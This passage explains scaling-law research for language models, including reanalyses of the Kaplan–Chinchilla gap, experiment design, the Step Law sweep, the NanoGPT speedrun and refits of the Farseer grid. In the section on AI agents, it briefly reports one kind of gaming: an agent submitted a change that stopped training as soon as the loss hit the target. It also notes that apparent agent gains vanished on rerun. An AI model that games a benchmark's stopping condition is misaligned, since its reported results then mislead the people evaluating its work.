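Pearce and Song used models of the same sizes to test Hoffmann's suspicion about decay. With one cosine schedule per model, as Kaplan and colleagues had used, the exponent was 0.46. With six training lengths per model and a decay matched to each, as in the Chinchilla study, it was 0.49. If Hoffmann's explanation were right, matching the decay would have lowered the exponent, but it rose slightly. Using one learning rate for all five models instead of the best for each had a larger effect, raising the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58. Pearce and Song give no error bars, and with five models the difference between 0.46 and 0.49 could easily be noise. The gap between 0.49 and 0.74 is far too wide to be noise, but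 embeddings make up nearly all the parameters of models this small, so the effect of counting them should be strongest in this range.

### Removing Kaplan's choices one at a time

Porian and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, with budgets from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly the scale of Kaplan's study. They used two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2, the second of which resembles Kaplan's data. For each budget, they interpolated between the measured losses to find the model size with the lowest loss. They did not fit a parabola, so they avoided the bias that Czech and colleagues found in that method.

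They began by copying Kaplan's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters, and then changed one thing after another.

| Setting | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's budget (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
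| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Tuned optimizer settings, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

The last layer, or head, turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its matrix has the same dimensions as the embedding matrix, but looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, while the head needs a full matrix multiplication for every token. Kaplan and colleagues left that work out of their count. The head holds 94% of the parameters used in such multiplications in the smallest of Porian's models and 8% in the largest. Counting the head needed no new training because it changes only the calculated size and compute of the same runs.

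Kaplan's training itself had a fault in its warmup, which lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At the smallest budget, the 5-million-parameter model could train on only about 400 million tokens and would have stopped a quarter of the way through warmup. Small models therefore had to train for longer than they otherwise should. Once they had finished warmup, the best number of tokens grew only slowly, so nearly all additional compute went into model size and the exponent for model size came out high. Porian and colleagues gave each model a warmup of one token per parameter. On a model of 108 million parameters, warmups from half to four times that length changed the loss by at most 0.01.

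They then tested Hoffmann's suspicion by matching the learning rate decay to each run's length. The exponent moved only from 0.602 to 0.571. Kaplan's runs had almost no decay in practice, because it was never best to train on more than 10 billion tokens at these budgets. By that point, a cosine schedule of 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Matching the decay lowers the loss, by more at larger budgets, but hardly changes the best division of compute.

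The final change was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and β₂, which sets how long the AdamW optimizer averages the squared gradients. A 5-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter gets only about 200 updates with Kaplan's batch size, compared with about 2,500 with the tuned one. Finding these settings took a sweep of 642 runs on models of up to 221 million parameters.

Three changes lowered the exponent from 0.835 to 0.497. Counting the head lowered it by 0.129, shortening the warmup by 0.104 and using the tuned settings by 0.105. The decay step in the table is a side test because the tuned runs used a constant learning rate.

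The whole project took 22,300 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs and 3.03 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla alone. The tuning sweep used 2.04 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Porian and colleagues estimate that they could have found similar settings with a fourteenth of the sweep's compute by tuning models of up to 57 million parameters and using a simple rule for β₂.

### Can small runs predict large ones?

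The fit to the tuned runs gives a best size of 77 billion parameters at Chinchilla's budget, with a 95% interval of 70 to 86 billion. DeepMind chose 70 billion. Chinchilla's budget is about 23,000 times the largest one used in the fit, so this result is good evidence that small experiments can guide large ones if researchers adjust every setting to the model's size. All three of Kaplan's problems shrink with scale. The head becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to training, and the loss becomes less sensitive to tuning.

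But Porian and colleagues knew the answer they were looking for, and some of their choices may have helped them reach it. They tuned each model at 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, so the settings might favour models trained at that ratio. To check this, they used losses that the sweep had recorded earlier in training to estimate what ideal tuning at every ratio would have achieved. For the smaller budgets, the exponent moved from 0.483 to 0.457, further from Kaplan's value. They did not report runs that combined the tuned settings with matched decay, which had lowered the exponent by 0.03 before the tuning. If it did so again, the result would fall somewhat below 0.5.

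Porian and colleagues tested their fit outside its range. The fit predicts that 901 million parameters is the best size for a budget of about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, three times the largest budget in the fit. They trained a model of that size once with the settings their formulas prescribed, and its loss, 2.943, fell within the predicted trend. Twelve other combinations of batch size and learning rate gave higher losses.

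### How much the parameter count explains

Both groups reject learning-rate decay as the main cause. Both also start with the same correction to the parameter count, which adds one matrix of vocabulary size times width. Pearce and Song add the embedding matrix because they think it contributes to what the model can do, and Porian and colleagues add the head because it uses compute. But Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to this correction, while it accounts for well under half in Porian and colleagues' sequence of corrections.

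Some of this difference comes from the starting point. Porian and colleagues explain the fall from Kaplan's raw 0.88, while Pearce and Song explain the fall from the adjusted 0.73, which already allows for the oversized batches. Porian and colleagues also ran a version that matches the adjusted law, using tuned settings but keeping the long warmup and not counting the head, and got 0.717. Counting the head and shortening the warmup together account for the remaining drop of 0.22 to 0.497, but how much each contributes is unknown.

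The 0.129 in the table also depends on the order of the corrections. Porian and colleagues counted the head while long warmups and large batches were still hurting the small models' training, and the recount might have a larger or smaller effect on well-trained models. Pearce and Song's formula seems to overstate the effect of leaving out the matrix. For the vocabulary and budgets that Porian and colleagues used, it gives an exponent of about 0.8 from that omission alone, while the actual runs reached only 0.717 with the omission and the long warmup together. Pearce and Song call their simulated exponents a slight overestimate.

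The reanalysis correctly identified a large distortion that fades with scale, and it used almost no compute. Measuring the warmup problem required new training runs, because the Chinchilla formula describes models that DeepMind had trained with reasonable settings and contains no information about models that stop in the middle of warmup.

Readers could at least have suspected the warmup without new runs. Porian and colleagues point out that in Kaplan's own plot, which had been public for four years, the best number of updates for many compute budgets was at or below 3,000, the length of the warmup.

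### Work since 2024

The disagreement between the two studies seems to be unresolved. The closest attempt to settle it is another reanalysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), which found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts are ambiguous. For all 50 models the Chinchilla paper lists, the reported size differs from the size a standard formula gives for that architecture, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Refitting the scaling law with either set of sizes still gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

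They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. In one test, they added or subtracted the same number of parameters, from 4 million to 40 million, for every model, which crudely imitates counting or not counting the embeddings. The fitted α ranged from 0.199, when they subtracted the most, to 0.481, when they added the most, while β showed no trend. With β at its usual 0.37, those values correspond to exponents for model size of about 0.65 and 0.43. An error in the parameter count can therefore change the exponent a lot even in data from larger models, although subtracting 40 million removes almost all of the smallest model's parameters.

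Schaeffer and colleagues call their result quantitatively similar to both 2024 accounts, but the comparison is weak. They write that counting the extra matrix raised α by 0.080 in Porian's study and by 0.231 in Pearce and Song's, nearly three times as much. Converting exponents into α with β held at 0.366 gives the same numbers. The 0.231 then corresponds to the whole gap between Kaplan's 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.50, so using it assumes that the count explains the whole gap.

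Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) support the general lesson about tuning in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They fit a separate training recipe for each model design they compare, because badly scaled settings produce a worse law, but they don't discuss the Kaplan gap. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives an older explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to extrapolation from models that had not trained to convergence. Porian's tuned runs count against this, since they also stopped far short of convergence and gave an exponent of 0.50.

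Differences between datasets are also unresolved. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, while Porian and colleagues got 0.518. They suspect that DeepSeek's models saw the same text several times, because the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens. Testing that would take new runs.

Splitting the remaining 0.22 between the parameter count and the warmup would not need new training runs. Porian and colleagues released their data and code, and their tuned runs already have short warmups. Anyone could refit those runs with the head left out of the parameter count, and the resulting rise above 0.497 would be the effect of the count on well-trained models.

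## Shared baselines and one set of runs for several questions

Porian and colleagues got a second result from their tuning sweep by reusing losses recorded during the runs. A laboratory can also plan for reuse before training by designing one set of runs to answer several questions or serve several researchers. How much compute this saves depends on how the runs are arranged.

### Three changes in 24, 16 or 8 runs

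Suppose three researchers each want to test a change to the same training recipe. Change A removes duplicate documents, B uses a new optimizer, and C alters the model's design. Identical runs end at slightly different losses, with a standard deviation σ, so each researcher wants four runs with the change and four without. The average of four runs has variance σ²/4. The difference between two such averages has variance σ²/2, so its standard error is about 0.7σ.

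The three tests take 24 runs if each researcher trains a separate baseline, but 16 if they share four baseline runs. Each comparison is still four runs against four, so sharing doesn't make it less precise.

A full factorial design trains one model for every combination of the changes: none, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. To measure A, the researchers compare the average loss of the four runs that include it with the average of the four that don't. Two runs on each side include B and two include C, so the effects of B and C cancel. Grouping the same eight runs by B, and then by C, measures those changes with the same precision. Statisticians call an effect averaged over the other changes a main effect. The design needs few runs because every run counts in all three comparisons, whereas with a shared baseline the runs with A don't help measure B.

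The same reasoning works for k changes, each measured as precisely as r runs against r:

| Design | Three changes, r = 4 | k changes | Nine changes, r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate baselines | 24 | 2kr | 108 |
| Shared baseline, equal arms | 16 | (k+1)r | 60 |
| Shared baseline with √k times as many runs | 15 | r(1+√k)²/2 | 48 |
| Factorial | 8 | 2r | 12 |

An arm is a group of runs with the same settings. Comparing k treatments with a baseline takes 2k arms if each treatment has its own baseline, but only k+1 if they share one. With equal arms, sharing therefore takes (k+1)/(2k) of the runs. This fraction falls towards a half as k grows, so the saving is always less than half.

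An extra baseline run makes all k comparisons with the baseline more precise, while an extra run of one change helps only that change's comparison. With m baseline runs and n runs of each change, the variance of a comparison is σ²(1/m + 1/n) and the total number of runs is m + kn. Their product is σ²(1 + k + m/n + kn/m), which is smallest when m is √k times n. For the same precision, this design takes (1+1/√k)²/4 of the runs that separate baselines take. The saving is 56% with nine changes and approaches three quarters as k grows. However, each change gets fewer runs, which makes comparisons between two changes less precise.

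A factorial design tests k changes with 1/k of the runs that k separate experiments would need. A full factorial of nine changes would have 512 combinations, but researchers can choose 12 of them so that each change is present in half the runs and, for any two changes, equal numbers of runs have both, only the first, only the second, and neither. The number of runs must be larger than k.

### What sharing costs

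The factor of k applies only if the changes don't interact, meaning that the effect of one doesn't depend on whether another is present. Suppose A and B each lower the loss by 0.04 when used alone, but they fix the same problem, so using both also lowers it by 0.04. Researchers who test each change separately against a baseline will expect 0.08 from the pair. In a factorial design, the estimated effect of A is 0.02, the average of 0.04 without B and zero with it, which is wrong in both cases.

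The full factorial lets researchers check whether the effect of A depends on B, because they can calculate that effect with and without B. But each of those estimates compares two runs with two others, and the standard error of the difference between them is twice that of a main effect. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs. The 12-run design is worse because it mixes interactions between pairs of changes into the main effects of the other changes.

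A shared baseline has a different weakness, which is that an error in it affects every comparison. If σ is 0.01, the average of four baseline runs will be at least 0.01 worse than its true value about one time in forty. All three changes then look at least 0.01 better than they are, and the laboratory may adopt all three even if none of them helps. With separate baselines, the same bad luck would mislead only one researcher.

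Researchers who share runs also have to accept the same model size, data and version of the code, and wait for the same runs. A researcher working alone can abandon a bad idea after one run, but in a factorial design, a change that makes training fail ruins half the runs for everybody.

### The Step Law sweep

The best learning rate depends on the batch size, so tuning the two separately risks missing the best combination. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese AI company StepFun, varied both together. They call the resulting formula Step Law. Their grid has eight learning rates from 0.0007 to 0.0078, each √2 times the last, and eight batch sizes from 32,768 to 4,194,304 tokens, each double the last, which makes 64 possible runs for one model size and one amount of text. The sweep covered seven model sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters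 and five amounts of text from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens.

Altogether they trained 3,700 models, including side experiments with other model shapes and text mixtures, using nearly a million Nvidia H800 GPU-hours. At the largest scale, they trained 120 models of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Those 120 runs would take about 200,000 GPU-hours, assuming the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token and a sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per GPU.

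Li and colleagues fitted two formulas to 1,912 of the runs, for N parameters and D training tokens:

best peak learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

best batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

Doubling the amount of text therefore raises the best batch size by about half and the best learning rate by about a quarter. Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 39% and leaves the batch size alone. (Li and colleagues write at one point that the best learning rate rises with model size, but their own exponent is negative.)

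They left the largest setting out of the fit to test the formulas on it. For that setting, the formulas give a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens, and the loss was within 0.09% of the best of the 120 runs. The rule from Porian and colleagues came within 0.37%, and older rules from OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek came within about 0.9%. On a loss of 2.3, these gaps are 0.002, 0.009 and 0.02.

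This is good evidence that the settings work, but weaker evidence for the exact exponents, because there is only one test point and the loss is nearly flat around the best settings, so a somewhat wrong formula would also score well. The best settings varied in the side experiments, where Li and colleagues tuned eight models of 429 million parameters with different shapes, each on 8 billion tokens. The best learning rate ranged from 0.00098 to 0.00195, and the best batch was either 131,072 or 262,144 tokens. The formulas give 0.0014 and 262,000.

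Anyone who uses the formulas also has to use the same training setup. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), which estimates new coefficients for models smaller than those in the sweep, points out that Step Law predicts only the peak learning rate, because every run used the same schedule. That schedule included a warmup of 2,000 updates. A run on 2 billion tokens with a batch of 1,048,576 gets only about 1,900 updates, so it ends before the warmup is complete. Kaplan's long warmup put short runs at a disadvantage in the same way. In the Step Law sweep, the warmup may have made large batches look worse than they are when there is little text, in which case the exponent of 0.571 is somewhat too high.

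*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) trained models at 134 combinations of model size and amount of training text, taking the learning rate and batch size for each from the Step Law formulas instead of running its own search. Trying all 64 settings at every point would have taken more than 8,500 runs, and a more realistic search of four trials per point would still have quadrupled the number of runs. However, the grid goes up to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 billion tokens, well beyond the range of the StepFun sweep. If the formulas give worse settings outside that range, the error would end up in the scaling law.

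The Chinchilla formula predicts loss by adding a penalty for limited model size to one for limited training text, which assumes that neither depends on the other. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which lets them interact. On three runs much larger than those in the fit, this reduced the average error in predicted loss from 5.2% to 0.7%. They then fitted both formulas to only the edges of the grid, where either the model is small or there is little training text, using about a fifth of the compute. The error was 1.2% with the interaction and 14.6% without it.

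Most runs in a sweep like StepFun's have poor settings and are used in the fit mainly to locate the best settings. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) instead fits a law with separate terms for the batch size and the number of updates. Runs with a poor batch size also help to fit this law, so it needs significantly fewer runs.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

People can share a baseline without joining a laboratory. The NanoGPT speedrun, run by the researcher Keller Jordan, is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. It started from a 124-million-parameter replication of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Each accepted record comes with its code and becomes the baseline for the next contributor.

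The project's description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, sets a fixed target loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Contributors may not change the training or test text, and after the 21st record Jordan also banned some settings that make the code slow to compile. Almost anything else is allowed. Because the loss varies between identical runs, contributors must submit enough logs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss reaches the target.

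The first run in the NanoGPT speedrun took 45 minutes in May 2024. The record fell to 24.9 minutes in October 2024 with a new optimizer called Muon, to about 5 minutes in November, and to 2.93 minutes in January 2025. Later gains were smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 and roughly estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous record, after dozens of failed experiments.

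A shared setup matters when the gains are this small. After the 21st record, Jordan changed how he timed runs, and the same training code took 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933. That difference of nearly four seconds is larger than most of the later improvements, so he had to re-time the old record before anyone could compare a new one with it.

A run at the May 2026 record takes eleven GPU-minutes. That costs about 54 cents at the price Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as paying, about $73 for three hours on a machine with eight H100s. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, interviewed two contributors who together had 25 of the 82 records up to April. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Contributors commonly try ideas on a single GPU and use all eight only for final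 experiments.

METR estimates that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, a cost it rounds to $2,500. This is probably too low because it leaves out background thinking, on which one of the two contributors estimated he spent about 500 hours over the year. Both contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed.

### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

Muon is the best evidence that methods developed in small contests can work for large models. An ordinary optimizer often changes a matrix of parameters mostly in a few directions. Muon adjusts each update so that it has a similar size in every direction. On the speedrun, this cut the amount of training text needed by about a third while adding less than 2% to the time per step. Jordan had worked out many of its details in an even smaller contest, for classifying tiny images. METR (2026), an April review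 of the first 77 speedrun records, notes that two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were trained with Muon.

Jordan also scaled up the October 2024 code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a commonsense sentence-completion test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's replication. Karpathy has since moved many of the speedrun's improvements into nanochat, his project for training small chat models.

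These checks cover only some of the changes and, except for Muon, only models up to moderate size. Jordan expects that some tricks won't scale, particularly those that force extra structure on the model, such as capping the scores it gives to tokens. The contest has also produced less new knowledge than the record history suggests. METR found that techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted techniques 3.0-fold and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6-fold, which multiply to the total speedup of about 31. Later records relied more on invention.

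### AI agents as contributors

Between late 2025 and early 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four shallow to moderate in originality, but similar to recent human records. One agent, Station, discovered that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

METR's July study measured what agents achieve for a given amount of money. It started six AI models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, gave each one 32 GPUs, and spent up to $10,000 on each over five days. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Because an agent keeps the best of many noisy scores, METR reran the promising solutions at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, but Claude Opus 4.8 had a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 had one of about 1%.

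If a 1% speedup costs people $2,500, they would have gained about 4% for $10,000. On that assumption, the agents were ahead only at small budgets, up to about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These break-even points depend heavily on the guess about human cost, and rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if a 1% speedup costs people $10,000. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would help little on other models. He rejected one change that stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target.

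Agents have done better on a separate track that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the AI company Prime Intellect let two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, work on this track for two weeks on idle GPUs. They did about 10,000 runs in 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. People intervened about 100 times. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline, and both relied on methods that human contributors had published.

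The agents also ran into interactions between their changes. They kept adding new ones and seldom tested whether the earlier ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had them remove components one at a time and retune some settings, Claude Code's result improved by about 20 steps, because some of the components had been making it worse. Only about 5% of the runs went into this kind of pruning.

Newer models have lowered the step count further. On Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a leaderboard for the same track, Claude Fable 5 has reached 2,726 steps, down from 3,010 after its first 24 hours, and Claude Opus 5 has reached 2,920. GPT-5.5 is at 3,234 there, but Codex reached 2,950 with the same model in May, after several restarts and with newer human records to copy. An agent's score on a public baseline therefore depends partly on how much of other people's work it could see.

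## Released training results that later studies fitted again

Speedrun contributors reuse each other's code but still have to train models to test a change. Reusing published losses avoids that training. In June 2025, the StepFun team behind the Step Law sweep released the losses from the Farseer grid, probably the largest public set of modern-scale runs that share one training recipe. Three other groups have since fitted formulas to the grid, and they disagree about part of what it shows.

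### The Farseer grid

Li and colleagues trained about 1,000 models in an 18-month project that used roughly 3 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost $6 million at the $2 an hour that Czech and colleagues assumed. Later studies mostly reuse a grid of 404 runs, which covers 25 model sizes from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 55 amounts of text from 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. Most combinations are missing, because each size has its own set of text amounts, usually 11 to 18 of them. The largest models stop at around 100 billion tokens, but the grid still runs from about 0.3 to 1,800 tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues used the same kind of architecture and the same mix of text for all the models, and chose learning rates and batch sizes with the help of the Step Law formulas.

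Li and colleagues checked Chinchilla's assumption that the training penalty doesn't depend on model size by subtracting the losses of runs with the same model size and neighbouring text budgets. The subtraction cancels everything that depends on size alone. The differences fell as a power of the amount of text, but the power and the coefficient changed with model size. They therefore wrote the loss as

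L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

where U, B and A are each a function of model size with three fitted constants.

They tested this formula on six runs outside the fitted range, including a model of 25.1 billion parameters. The average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. In their abstract, they call this a 433% reduction, but an error can't fall by more than 100%. The Chinchilla formula's error is a little over five times as large, so the new formula cuts it by about 81%.

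They also concluded that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, and noted that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 follow this trend. The match is weak evidence because laboratories often train past the optimum on purpose.

The conference version, *Predictable Scale (Part II) --- Farseer*, links to the code, results, training logs and models. Li and colleagues wrote that a more concise formula might exist and invited others to look for it.

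### One extra exponent

Videau and colleagues proposed a formula they call the Skaling law, which has six constants, compared with nine in Farseer's formula and five in Chinchilla's. They first tested whether a new formula was needed. If the Chinchilla formula is right, doubling the training text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one, so the mixed second derivative of the loss with respect to model size and amount of text is zero everywhere.

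Videau and colleagues estimated this derivative from the Farseer losses. Around each point they fitted a smooth surface to the nearest runs, weighting the closest most heavily, and took the derivative from the surface's coefficients. The derivative was mostly negative across the grid, which means that a larger model gains more from extra text. The mostly negative sign is stronger evidence than the nonzero values, because noise alone would also produce values different from zero. The interaction is modest. Ten times as much text raises the benefit of an extra parameter by about a third.

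The Skaling law adds an exponent k to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, reducing one penalty lowers the loss more when the other is small. For example, if k is 0.5, halving a size penalty of 4 lowers the loss by 0.38 when the training penalty is also 4, but by 0.50 when the training penalty is 1. The exponent doesn't change the rule for dividing a compute budget, because whatever minimizes the sum in the brackets also minimizes its power. But adding the exponent does change the fitted values of A, B, α and β, and therefore the recommended division.

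To test the formula, Videau and colleagues held out the three largest model sizes and the three longest runs at every other size, which left 302 runs for fitting. They then repeated the fit using only the low-compute edges of the grid, as they had with their own runs. These runs form an L on a chart of model size against amount of training text. Only the training penalty changes along one arm, and only the size penalty changes along the other.

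| Runs to predict | Chinchilla, all 302 runs | Skaling, all 302 runs | Chinchilla, L-shape | Skaling, L-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 runs with larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 4.32% | 0.89% |
| 66 runs with more text | 1.98% | 0.88% | 3.29% | 1.35% |
| 7 runs far outside the grid | 2.46% | 2.31% | 9.82% | 1.51% |
| Compute of the fitted runs (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²² | 5.0 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 5.1 × 10²¹ |

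The L-shape saves nine tenths of the compute and loses little accuracy with the Skaling law. It works poorly with the Chinchilla formula, which has no interaction between model size and amount of training text. This omission causes the largest errors in the runs at the edges, where size and text are most out of balance.

The seven far-off runs are the test closest to how laboratories use these formulas, and on them the new exponent barely improved the full-grid fit. In an appendix experiment, Videau and colleagues refitted both formulas to differences between pairs of runs, which cancels the floor E, a constant that the data barely determine. The Chinchilla formula's error on the seven runs fell from 2.46% to 0.79%, while the Skaling law's fell only to 1.55%, reversing their ranking. At least on this test, most of the old formula's error came from how people fitted it.

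### What Meta's own runs added

Videau and colleagues used StepFun's data and 134 runs of their own, which had a different vocabulary and a text mix with 30% code and 10% mathematics. The runs in their fit took 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixteenth as much as the runs in the Farseer fit.

The new runs gave k = 0.31, close to the 0.41 from the Farseer grid, so the interaction is not unique to StepFun's training. It may still depend on how a laboratory trains its models. On the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the Chinchilla paper, k was 0.77 and the Skaling law predicted about as well as the old formula. Videau and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned settings can hide the interaction.

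Li and colleagues concluded from the Farseer data that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. Under the Skaling law, the best ratio for the same data falls, roughly as compute to the power −0.11. Two estimates that assume no formula also showed a fall, with exponents of −0.14 and −0.15. On Meta's own runs, however, the Skaling law gives a rising ratio. Videau and colleagues concluded that the direction depends on the data and the architecture.

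The two grids may disagree partly because they count parameters differently. The Farseer sizes leave out embeddings. Including them raises a model listed at 201 million parameters to 335 million, but raises the largest only from 6.4 to 6.8 billion. Pearce and Song showed that leaving out embeddings makes the best model size appear to grow faster than the square root of compute, and so makes tokens per parameter appear to fall. Meta's sizes seem to include embeddings. Its smallest model is listed at 134 million parameters, but its seven layers of width 672 hold only about 40 million. One embedding matrix for its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would account for another 86 million. Anyone could test this explanation without training a model, because the Farseer paper lists both counts for most of its models.

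The direction matters a great deal in extrapolation. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula fitted to the Farseer grid gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling law and the formula-free estimates give 20 to 40. Videau and colleagues call this budget one order of magnitude beyond the data, but it is nearly 5,000 times the 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP used by the largest run in the grid.

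### One formula for five published grids

Most language models used to read each piece of training text once. As fresh text runs short, laboratories repeat it, and the Chinchilla formula has no way to distinguish new text from repeated text. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) separate the number of different tokens D from the total number of tokens read T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

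The first two terms of h are the familiar penalties for limited size and limited training. The third describes overfitting, in which a large model memorises a small body of text and predicts new text worse. L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000. Since h/(1 + h) lies between 0 and 1, the predicted loss stays between E and L₀, whereas the Chinchilla formula goes to infinity as the model or the text shrinks to nothing. The formula becomes Chinchilla's when h is small, overfitting is negligible and every token is new.

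Bryant and Liu fitted this formula and five older ones to five published grids. Each time, they left out the tenth of the runs that used the most compute and then predicted the results of those runs.

| Source of the runs | Chinchilla formula | Best of the other older formulas | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, recovered from the figure | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated text | 9.3% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
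| Gadre and colleagues, up to 640 tokens per parameter | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Porian and colleagues | 9.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Farseer | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The new formula came first on all five, but the evidence is weaker than Bryant and Liu suggest. To compare two formulas, they refitted both to 200 random resamples of the same runs and counted which one won more often. On the grid from Porian and colleagues, the new formula beat its closest rival in only 62% of the resamples. Bryant and Liu call this result highly significant because they treat the 200 comparisons as independent trials. But the resamples all come from the same runs, so doubling their number would shrink the p-value without adding evidence.

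A larger problem is that four of the five grids contain no repeated text. In those runs T equals D, so they can't separate the effect of reading more text from the effect of reading new text, which the formula was meant to do. Only the grid from Muennighoff and colleagues can test that. Bryant and Liu therefore used 206 GPU-hours to train their own models on handwritten digits, small photographs, a physics simulation and children's stories. On the stories, the only language data, the new formula predicted the high-compute runs with an error of 18%, compared with 8% for an older formula for repeated text. Their worked example of how to spend money on data and compute uses made-up constants for the overfitting term, so it illustrates the method but gives no reliable prices.

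The studies also disagree about Farseer's nine-constant formula. In Bryant and Liu's comparison it came second on the Farseer runs, well ahead of Chinchilla's, but Videau and colleagues found it worse than Chinchilla's on most of the runs they used. The two studies held out different runs, and the formula is hard to fit. Li and colleagues had started an ordinary optimizer from more than 30,000 points and still got errors about ten times as large as with their own step-by-step method. Videau and colleagues tried that method too, without much improvement. The ranking of formulas on fixed data therefore depends partly on the optimizer used to fit them.

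### What no refit can recover

Better fitting can't make up for runs that nobody did. The clearest case is a laboratory that trains all its models with the same number of tokens per parameter, as many do because they want each model to be efficient. If D = kN for every run, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β + E

If α and β are equal and every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, k, the two penalties combine into (A + B/k^α)/N^α, and the runs determine only the sum in brackets. For example, if both exponents are 0.35 and k is 20, A = 500 with B = 2,000 predicts the same loss for every run as A = 800 with B = 1,144. More data or more precise data at that ratio cannot show which pair is right, but the best ratio is about 52 tokens per parameter for the first pair and about 3 for the second.

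In practice α and β are close but not equal, so the data contain a little information about A and B separately. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) measure how little in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. They use a condition number, which here compares how sharply the data determine the best-determined combination of A and B with how sharply they determine the worst. With a single ratio, this number grows as one over the square of the gap between α and β. The gap is 0.054 in the unrounded published Chinchilla fit and 0.018 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the condition number is about nine times as large with the corrected values.

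Their remedy is a test that a laboratory can apply before it trains anything. It needs only the planned ratios k and a rough guess at β. The laboratory calculates k^(−β) for each ratio and takes the variance of the results, which has to reach

(1 + average of k^(−2β))² / κ

where κ is the largest condition number that the laboratory will accept. With κ = 100 and β = 0.28, a plan with 20 and 200 tokens per parameter narrowly fails, while one with 5 and 500 passes easily. Adding ratios between the two extremes doesn't help much. The variance depends mainly on how far apart the extremes are.

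Kricheli and colleagues could apply the test to 24 published studies. Eleven passed and thirteen failed, including three that had used a single ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla runs passed with more than five times the required variance, which partly explains why a refit from a figure could work so well. Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four, and Kricheli and colleagues describe such fits as poorly determined but still usable.

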